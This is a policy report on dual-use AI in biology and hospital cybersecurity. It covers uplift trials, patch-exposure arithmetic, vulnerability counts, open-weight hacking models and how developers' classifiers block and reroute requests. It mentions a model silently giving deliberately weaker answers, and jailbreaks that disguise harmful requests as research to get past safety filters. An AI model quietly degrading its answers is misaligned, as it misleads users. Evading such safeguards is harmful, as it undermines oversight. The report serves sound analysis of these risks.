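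That typical figure is an average over a public database with many designers and targets, so it isn't a controlled comparison. Anthropic also chose mostly well-studied targets and allowed up to 2,500 hours of computing on a powerful chip for each target in the one-at-a-time runs. Comparisons on the same target are more informative. For one protein, TREM2, Adaptyv Bio found a hit rate of 80% for Claude's designs and 38.3% for similar entries from its own competition. For another target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, none of Claude's 90 designs was confirmed to bind.

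Tight binding also matters because it can let a drug work at a lower dose. On three targets, Mythos 5.1's binders held ten times as tightly as the best competition entries. One of those targets is a surface protein of Nipah virus, which causes a deadly brain infection. The comparison for that target excludes a rival design that was about as good but attached to a different part of the protein. A binder for Nipah might one day become a treatment, but designing one requires a model with knowledge of how a dangerous virus enters cells, which is why developers treat molecular design as dual-use.

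Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which scores 85.1% on the company's benchmark for binder design, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. These scores are not laboratory hit rates. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also lists a score of 82.6% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper and more widely available model, with safeguards switched off. A restricted model can therefore be only slightly more skilled than an ordinary one, and much of what a vetted customer gains is permission to use those skills.

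OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind covers a broader range of tasks. OpenAI says the model helps drug companies review literature, work out what a genetic sequence does, plan experiments and analyse data. R&D World reported that an update in mid-2026 also improved its laboratory troubleshooting. These tasks come early in drug development, which takes 10 to 15 years from choosing a target to approval in the United States, so no medicine that began with GPT-Rosalind can have reached patients yet.

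Some of this help is available without restricted access. Anthropic gave Opus 5, a generally available model, the raw instrument files from a chemical sample. In 19 minutes, the model calculated the sample's purity as 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. Tarnbrook's chemists could use such a model for routine analysis while its virologists waited for approval.

### Uplift on a computer

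Researchers measure uplift by giving one group a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their performance. Early studies found little uplift. OpenAI's 100-person study of GPT-4 found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

Newer models produced a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 could program, and most completed one long computer-based task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult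 several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of correct answers. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the rounded percentages give

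(0.17 / 0.83) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9,

which is close to the published figure. In ordinary terms, people with models got about three and a half times as many answers right, and still got most of them wrong.

On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% without them, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices using AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not show that the novices were better virologists. The models alone often outscored the novices using them.

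The exception was a long virology design task, on which participants with and without models scored about the same. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and it already supplied the information they needed. This suggests that the gains on other tasks may have come mainly from models' help with finding and connecting information. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

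Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They inferred this largely from what participants wrote about their work, and some may have mentioned no obstacle because their questions never triggered a safeguard. The study also predates the much stricter filters that Anthropic put on Fable 5.

### Uplift in a laboratory

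*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether such help carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

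The five tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus of the kind that carries gene therapies. Participants had to measure tiny volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the result cannot be due to them blocking requests.

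Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. It therefore provides good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. Forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without,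 so they seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for beginners.

A smaller pilot points the same way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. None of the ten had worked in a biology laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five using only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded. The groups were so small that one person's performance could change the result, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

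The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The later model made fewer such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Why the two kinds of result differ

The models do not explain this. Zhang's and Hong's groups both used leading systems from mid-2025. One of these, o3, had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

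The difference is partly due to what people could already find online. People without AI answered about 5% of the computer-based questions correctly, so the web helped them little and a model could add a lot. Growing cells is a standard technique with many free demonstrations, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video of someone handling a flask probably teaches sterile technique better than written advice does.

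Laboratory projects also require a series of successes, and a contaminated flask can undo a week of correct decisions, whereas a quiz gives credit for every correct answer. If three independent tasks each succeed 40% of the time, the chance of completing all three is 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If a model raised the success rate of one task to 55%, the chance of completing all three would increase only to 8.8%, and a trial with 77 people in each group would usually miss the difference.

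Beginners also had trouble getting good help from the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In the DNA assembly task, models often proposed the wrong DNA fragment, and novices were unlikely to notice. People with models ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

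That last obstacle may already be smaller, because it came from errors in the model's reasoning rather than a lack of manual skill, and newer systems have improved at this work. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind's largest gain over GPT-5.4 on a set of research tasks was in planning the DNA and enzymes for such assemblies. A repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial with today's models would probably find more uplift in DNA assembly than in sterile technique.

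### Insiders and stolen accounts

Even the novices in Hong and colleagues' study had advantages that a lone criminal would not have. The researchers gave them a working laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials or set up equipment. Tarnbrook's staff have the same advantages every day, along with the skills that the novices lacked. The table compares three people who might misuse a model.

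| What harmful work would need | Novice working alone | Tarnbrook laboratory employee | Outsider with a stolen Tarnbrook login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific planning | Partly, from a general-purpose model | Own training, and perhaps a restricted model | A restricted model, if the login reaches one |
| Practical skill | Little | Yes | Only what the thief already has |
| Equipment and materials | Very few | On site | Little, unless the login can place orders |
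| Unpublished data | None | Yes | Whatever the login can open |

A precedent from before modern AI is the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, equipment and material.

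Such a specialist would gain less from a model than a beginner would, mostly speed and help with troubleshooting. But Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some biological training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. At Tarnbrook, such a person might be a technician who grows cells every day but has never designed a virus. Hong and colleagues excluded people with such experience, so their reassuring result does not apply to her.

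Restricting access to AI models makes insiders a more important risk, because a malicious employee with approved access can already use them. So can a thief with an approved user's password, until the theft is noticed. Ordering accounts are trusted in a similar way. Companies that make synthetic DNA may check both the order and the customer, and a request from an established hospital looks more legitimate than one from a stranger. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists insider threats and compromised supply chains among the factors that weaken physical barriers.

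Data need protection for the same reason. At GPT-Rosalind's launch, Sean Bruich of Amgen called the field's data highly unique (pharmaphorum, *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI*). Unpublished measurements make a drug company's models better than its rivals'. If Tarnbrook's virologists have measured how changes to a respiratory virus affect its behaviour, their files could also supply some of the pathogen data that biological models now lack. Most thieves would probably prefer a valuable drug design, but the same locked storage protects both drug designs and virus data.

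### How much reassurance physical barriers give

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and it accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users. The company assessed that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state already employs skilled people, so it wouldn't be held back by problems that stop beginners, such as poor sterile technique. It might also build its own model or adapt one that anyone can download, which limits how much an American company's restrictions can achieve.

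Those who put more weight on physical barriers can cite the Boston trial, in which dozens of motivated people had two months, a good laboratory and unfiltered models, and almost none completed even a simplified version of the work. A real attacker would also have to buy materials without attracting attention, join the steps together and recover from failures. On this view, blocking biology questions is certain to hinder researchers, while preventing something that few of the people blocked could do anyway. The hindrance is considerable, since Anthropic acknowledges that Fable still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

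Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey dispute the assumption that tacit skill is such a strong barrier. They reported in 2025 that models of the time could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This is evidence about the quality of the guidance, which a beginner may still be unable to carry out, as the trial's participants showed. Accurate guidance is more worrying when the user already works in a laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that the practical barriers still hold but are weakening, so governments should monitor them and treat any reassurance as temporary.

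Automation is one reason to expect the physical barriers to misuse to weaken. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents controlled a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Cell culture is one of the skills on which the argument for these barriers depends. Such a robot is expensive and belongs to an institution, so for now it helps a well-equipped laboratory, and a dishonest employee there, more than someone working at home.

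The two camps also interpret the 1.4-fold estimate differently. One reasons that if a beginner's chance of success is close to zero, multiplying it by 1.4 leaves it close to zero. Supporters of restriction also multiply by the number of people who can use a model and the size of a possible epidemic, and conclude that the risk is large enough to justify restrictions. Neither camp can measure the starting probability, and the trial's upper estimate of 2.6 applies to models that are now several generations old.

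The evidence is strong enough to justify tight limits on a small set of tasks, mainly those that would make a pathogen more dangerous, because a trained person needs only a little help with them and the harm could be enormous. It gives much less support for blocking elementary biology, and Anthropic has already retreated from that. Most of Tarnbrook's virology falls between these two categories, and whether limits on it are justified depends on how much today's models help people who already have laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' design could test this safely, using the same harmless virus but technicians instead of undergraduates.

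## Cybersecurity: finding flaws faster than hospitals can fix them

Someone who obtains a working attack program only has to run it, whereas someone with a dangerous biological design still has to grow cells and handle tiny volumes of liquid. Tarnbrook's main protection against newly published software flaws has therefore been the time attackers needed to turn them into working attacks. This often took weeks, and a careful security team could usually repair the system first. AI has shortened the attackers' work much more than the hospital's repair work.

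### From discovery to installed fix

Suppose Tarnbrook's scheduling program contains a mistake that lets a stranger read other people's appointments. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and a program that takes advantage of it an exploit. The mistake may go unnoticed for years. An honest person who finds it tells the software's maker privately and usually sets a date for making it public, an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. The maker confirms the problem and releases a fix, called a patch. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are called CVEs. Tarnbrook remains exposed until its own staff install the patch.

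AI affects each stage differently:

| Stage | How AI helps attackers | How AI helps defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches products for unknown flaws | Searches the same code, ideally first |
| Private report and fix | Little, unless the attacker finds the same flaw | Confirms the flaw, drafts a patch and tests it |
| Publication | Compares the old and new versions and builds an exploit from the difference | Works out which of the organisation's systems have the flaw |
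| Installation | Looks for organisations that have not yet installed the patch | Helps with planning and testing, but the restarts and approvals remain |

The third stage is awkward for defenders because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the program before and after the patch to see which lines changed. This used to take a skilled person, but a model can now do much of it.

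Developers have begun to change their disclosure rules in response. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives software makers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with a serious flaw before the company publishes it, and 45 days for any other. Anthropic had assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw within a few months, but it now sees more such rediscoveries. It will negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. That exception covers the maker's deadline, however. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will share full technical details after 30 days instead of 45, when a hospital may still be testing the patch.

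The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation already begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This figure covers only the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a minority.

OpenEMR is a free health-record program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks that followed the publication of more than 100 CVEs for the program in November. Baines's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities and had issued many of these CVEs. It also set up vulnerable copies of OpenEMR in seven countries as decoys. The first batch of CVEs came out on 8 November, and the first attacks arrived the next day. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses, and some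 of the attackers had stolen database passwords. Because the targets were decoys, the counts don't show how many real clinics suffered a break-in. They do suggest that a clinic that patches monthly would have been too late, whether or not AI helped find the flaws.

### Why hospitals and drug makers install fixes slowly

Some hospital equipment outlasts the support for its software. A scanner bought in 2014 that runs Windows 7 may still take excellent pictures, but Microsoft ended routine support for Windows 7 in January 2020. Replacing the scanner could cost more than the security team's annual budget, and the scanner's own software may not run on a newer operating system.

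The manufacturer also has a say in when a hospital patches a medical device. An infusion pump delivers drugs at a set rate, and a patch that slowed its processor slightly might affect the dose. The manufacturer therefore tests the patch on the pump and tells hospitals when they may install it. A hospital that installs it sooner risks a malfunction and may lose the manufacturer's support. After approval, staff still have to find several hundred pumps, which nurses move from ward to ward, and take each one out of use to patch it.

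Tarnbrook's emergency department can't restart its computers at midnight to install a patch, as an office could. Before the record system goes down for even an hour, staff have to prepare paper forms and warn the laboratory, and a bad patch could keep it down for longer. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (CAL-CSIC), says that public bodies in general have long patch cycles because the public suffers when their systems stop.

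Drug factories have a different difficulty because manufacturing rules require them to validate the computers that control production, which means keeping documented proof that the computers consistently do what they should. If a technician patches the controller of a freeze dryer, the company must assess the change, repeat any affected tests and record who approved the result. Some biological drugs also grow in tanks for weeks, and stopping a controller halfway can ruin the batch. Factories therefore tend to save patches for planned shutdowns, which may be months apart.

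Suppliers add further steps. Many products contain the same free software components, so a flaw in one component can affect Tarnbrook's laboratory system, its door locks and its payroll. The component's author has to fix the flaw first, and then each supplier has to build the new version into its own product before Tarnbrook can install it. In December 2021, when researchers published a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, many organisations spent weeks just finding out which of their products contained Log4j.

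Hospitals also lack people and money. Errol Weiss is chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a nonprofit through which health organisations share warnings about attacks. In DHInsights' *What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?* (2026), he says the usual answer to what most challenges the sector's security chiefs is a lack of resources. If a model finds 50 flaws in an afternoon but a hospital has only two people to repair them, the faster discovery doesn't help much.

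### What past attacks did to care and production

The best-documented harm comes from attacks that happened before AI models could find software flaws, so it is evidence about the effects of an outage and not about AI.

The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May 2017 and disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts. Microsoft had released the patch on 14 March, so the affected hospitals had had 59 days to install it. The exploit behind the worm had been public since 14 April, 28 days before the attack. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. No hospital reported harm to a patient, but so many cancellations may have caused harm that nobody traced.

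A month later NotPetya, a destructive program that first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, stopped some production at the American drug company Merck. Merck borrowed doses of its cancer-preventing vaccine Gardasil 9 from a US government stockpile, partly because of the shutdown and partly because demand was higher than expected.

The clearest link between a cyberattack and a patient's death comes from London. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several hospitals, and two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood result, caused by the attack, had contributed to a patient's death. The link is weaker in a German case from 2020, when a woman died after an attack forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn her ambulance away.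 Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. German authorities connected that attack with a known flaw in Citrix remote-access products. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited vulnerabilities, lists the flaw among those that people were still trying to exploit in the first week of September 2026, based on attempts recorded by decoy systems.

Patching would not have prevented all of these outages. In the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments and claims for much of American medicine, the criminals got in through a system without multifactor authentication, a second check after the password. The attack disrupted hospitals across the country that had done nothing wrong.

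### Exposure when exploits arrive sooner

A hospital can count exposure as the time during which a working exploit exists and the fix is not yet installed. If day 0 is the release of the patch, then

exposure = day of installation − day of first working exploit,

or zero if the hospital finishes first. The following numbers are invented. Tarnbrook installs patches on its patient portal after 20 days, on its internal servers after 45 and on its infusion pumps after 180. In the past, attackers took 30 days to build an exploit from a patch. With a good model they take two.

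| System | Patch installed | Exposure with an exploit on day 30 | Exposure with an exploit on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient portal | Day 20 | 0 days | 18 days |
| Internal servers | Day 45 | 15 days | 43 days |
| Infusion pumps | Day 180 | 150 days | 178 days |

Tarnbrook has done nothing differently, yet its servers are now exposed for almost three times as long. The proportional change is smallest for the pumps, which were already badly exposed, and greatest for the portal, where the security team always used to patch flaws before attackers could exploit them but no longer does. An organisation that patches promptly can therefore lose more of its protection than one that never patched, although it remains safer overall.

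Suppose also that each day of exposure carries a 0.2% chance of a successful attack. The chance over *E* days is 1 − 0.998^*E*, which rises from 3% to 8% for the servers and from 26% to 30% for the pumps. The real daily chance would vary a great deal. It is higher for a portal open to the internet than for a pump on a closed network, and it probably jumps when someone publishes an exploit.

Tarnbrook would have to install patches by day 17 instead of day 45 to return the servers to 15 days of exposure. That may be feasible for the servers, but Tarnbrook could not do it for the pumps if the maker took three months to approve the patch. If attackers found the flaw themselves ten days before the patch was released, Tarnbrook would be exposed for ten days even if it installed the patch on the day of release.

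Hospitals can lower the daily chance of attack even when they can't shorten the exposure. Tarnbrook could move the pumps to a separate part of the network, so someone who broke into an office computer could not reach them. Jason Elrod, security chief at MultiCare Health System, told DHInsights, "I cannot make all my vulnerable systems invulnerable." He tries instead to make them harder to exploit and to limit how far an intruder can get.

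### The 2026 vulnerability count

The number of recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to the German news report *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws. Serious flaws also increased. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports about 1,300 of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

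Part of the increase has occurred because the catalogue's managers have let more organisations issue CVE numbers, as Zero Day Clock points out. Some flaws that would once have gone unrecorded now get an entry.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable. Because the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, this implies that the number exploited has also doubled, from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026 up to mid-November. The calculation is rough, because attackers may start using a flaw long after its publication and nobody sees every attack. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate such a share.

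The immediate effect on a security team is that it has more flaws to sort. If 3% of the year's entries concerned software that Tarnbrook uses, its analysts would have about 3,000 to consider, or 12 every working day. If attackers exploited 1.4% of those, that would be about 42 flaws. The analysts can't know in advance which ones, but they can make a decent guess, because exploitation is concentrated in a small, high-impact group of flaws, according to Tsarfaty and Begam's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026). They advise ranking flaws by the likelihood of exploitation, the exposure of the affected system, and the damage an intruder could do from there.

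Lists of flaws already under attack also help, but they have gaps. On 4 December, the best-known list, maintained by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, contained none of the eight OpenEMR flaws that attackers had used against VulnCheck's decoys.

### Found, reported and still not fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave vetted companies, and later some health systems, access to Mythos Preview. It has produced the most detailed public record of the gap between finding software flaws and fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines that record critically. As of 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It had published entries for 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. The total had grown by almost 12,000 in the preceding eight weeks, and the number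 marked as fixed had grown by 15.

Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates makes the record look worse than it is, because the candidates are a model's output and most had not been reviewed. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A fairer comparison uses the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By the end of November, it had confirmed patches for 629 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12%, which is higher than the November ledger indicated but still leaves most of the reported flaws open.

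The public record also misses some of the programme's benefit because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without telling anyone. These unreported repairs may make hospitals that use the products safer.

VulnCheck's other criticisms are harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of products, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Maintainers have to read every report, including the invalid ones. The number of duplicates, flaws that somebody else had already reported or fixed, rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck counts this against the project, but it is also good evidence for Anthropic's reason for shorter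 deadlines, because other people are finding the same flaws within months, and some of them may be criminals.

### Why more discoveries need not mean more attacks

Software flaws exist before anyone discovers them. Mythos Preview found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had been there for 27 years, and anyone with enough skill could have exploited it. If defenders find such flaws first and customers install the fixes, attackers have fewer left to exploit.

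A criminal who wants a hospital's files needs only one way in, and a stolen password is often easier to use than an exploit. Many flaws are useless for this because they only crash a program or require access the attacker doesn't have. The attacker also has to move through the network, copy or lock the data and collect a ransom, and 50,000 additional CVEs don't help with those steps.

The record so far is consistent with this. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July, and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping research more than exploitation. By November, VulnCheck could trace 442 CVEs to Anthropic and had seen attacks on two of them. Public exploit code has become more plentiful but less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck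 had reviewed over 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, most of the way to the previous year's total. Fakes were common, and VulnCheck usually rejected entries because they contained no exploit code.

This reassurance is weaker for hospitals than for most organisations. Publishing a flaw and its patch protects those who install the patch quickly, but it also shows attackers how to exploit everyone else. A software company that updates its servers overnight may benefit from every discovery, while a hospital that waits six months to patch its pumps could be worse off for part of that time. Models may also take over the slower parts of an attack, such as exploring a network, which would ease one of the limits on how many victims a criminal group can handle.

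### The Health-ISAC forecast

On 12 May 2026, Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics, a large American laboratory company, published a forecast that can be partly tested. *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) projected that Chinese firms would match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. It also predicted that unregulated models for finding vulnerabilities would spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026, through unrestricted releases or open-source versions.

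Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that simulates break-ins so that organisations can test their defences, is a precedent for the misuse of defensive tools. Criminals have used it against hospitals and others since 2012, and a joint effort to stop them made little headway until 2023, as TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* recounts. Three unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos Preview in April through a supplier's system, and Anthropic said it had cut them off.

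The forecast's most likely route was an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In June the Chinese developer Z.ai released one called GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 and its Chinese rival DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. The open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

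The next model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's AI testing centre, found it well below the frontier in July. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that took full control, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20. It completed the Institute's undefended 32-step simulation in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

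GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came much closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview and describes it as released without meaningful safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the results in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) support their comparison. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

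Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous by removing hacking material from the training data. It announced the model in October and released the weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. General improvements had more than doubled the score, while removing the material lowered it by about a tenth. This fits the earlier evidence that hacking skill comes largely from coding and reasoning.

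By December, the forecast had proved broadly right about the spread of the tools. A Chinese firm had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within about five months of its announcement, sooner than Health-ISAC expected. It was not clear that the firm had also matched it at carrying an attack through a whole network. The leading American developers had moved on to stronger models, so vetted defenders still had some advantage.

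The same spread helps defenders whose work is blocked by American developers' safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. Tarnbrook's analysts could use the model the same way on the hospital's own computers, without sending patient data to a supplier.

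The forecast also implied that sophisticated attacks on hospitals would become easier, but there is much less evidence for that. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of serious attacks using it, and he argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. That does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time for evidence to emerge, because intruders can stay hidden in a network for longer. Even when investigators find them, they can rarely tell which model the intruders ran on a private computer.

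## How developers filter biology and security requests

Each request to a closed model passes through the systems of the developer, or of a cloud company that resells the model, and either can check it. When a model runs on a private computer, only the user sees the requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two layers of protection. Developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests, and they also run a separate filter that screens requests and answers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all use such a filter. Anthropic's consists of safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block content they classify as hazardous.

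### One request from question to answer

Tarnbrook's virologist opens Fable 5.2 in Claude's chat application and asks which changes to a virus's outer shell would still let it assemble. Classifiers check her request and everything else the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that this includes attached files, search results and the model's memory, so text she never typed can trigger a block. A kidney specialist's dosing question might be blocked because of an attached toxicology paper.

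If no classifier fires, Fable answers. If the biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to a fallback model, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Requests for offensive hacking techniques go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The virologist sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until she changes it back, but her original question remains in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. If she turns automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead.

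Through the API, however, no second model answers a blocked request unless Tarnbrook's programmers have set up a fallback. The program receives a reply with the code 200, which normally means success on the web, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the code could file an empty reply as a finished result. If Tarnbrook ran 5,000 referral letters through the model overnight, someone would need to count the stop reasons to find out how many letters had been processed.

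Anthropic charges for biology requests blocked before any answer is produced, but not for security requests blocked at that point. It says charging for the biology requests helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the text produced so far, whatever the subject.

Anthropic disclosed its biology and security fallbacks from the start, but at launch it did not notify users when Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this drew a backlash from researchers and developers within hours. Anthropic now lists such requests among its visible fallbacks. A hidden downgrade would be especially risky in a hospital, because a doctor who believed the stronger model had answered would have no reason to check more carefully.

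### The rules behind the classifier

Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a set of written rules, which it cala constitution, that describe which content to block and which to allow. Staff use the rules to develop training data, train the classifier on those data and then test whether it blocks and allows the intended content. As a hypothetical example, the rules might allow questions about how a vaccine produces immunity and block questions about how to help a virus escape that immunity.

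Anthropic's filter deliberately blocks some biology requests that are very likely harmless, because the line between harmless requests and dual-use research is hard to draw. Requests range from clearly harmless, through dual-use research, to clearly harmful. A perfectly accurate filter could start blocking exactly where dual-use research begins. Anthropic's filter starts earlier, and the company calls the extra range of blocked requests the safety margin.

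The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes and for deception. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can make the request look more harmless by phrasing it as ordinary research, but a wide margin will still catch some of these requests. Attempts to get round the safeguards are called jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned after its suspension in June, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

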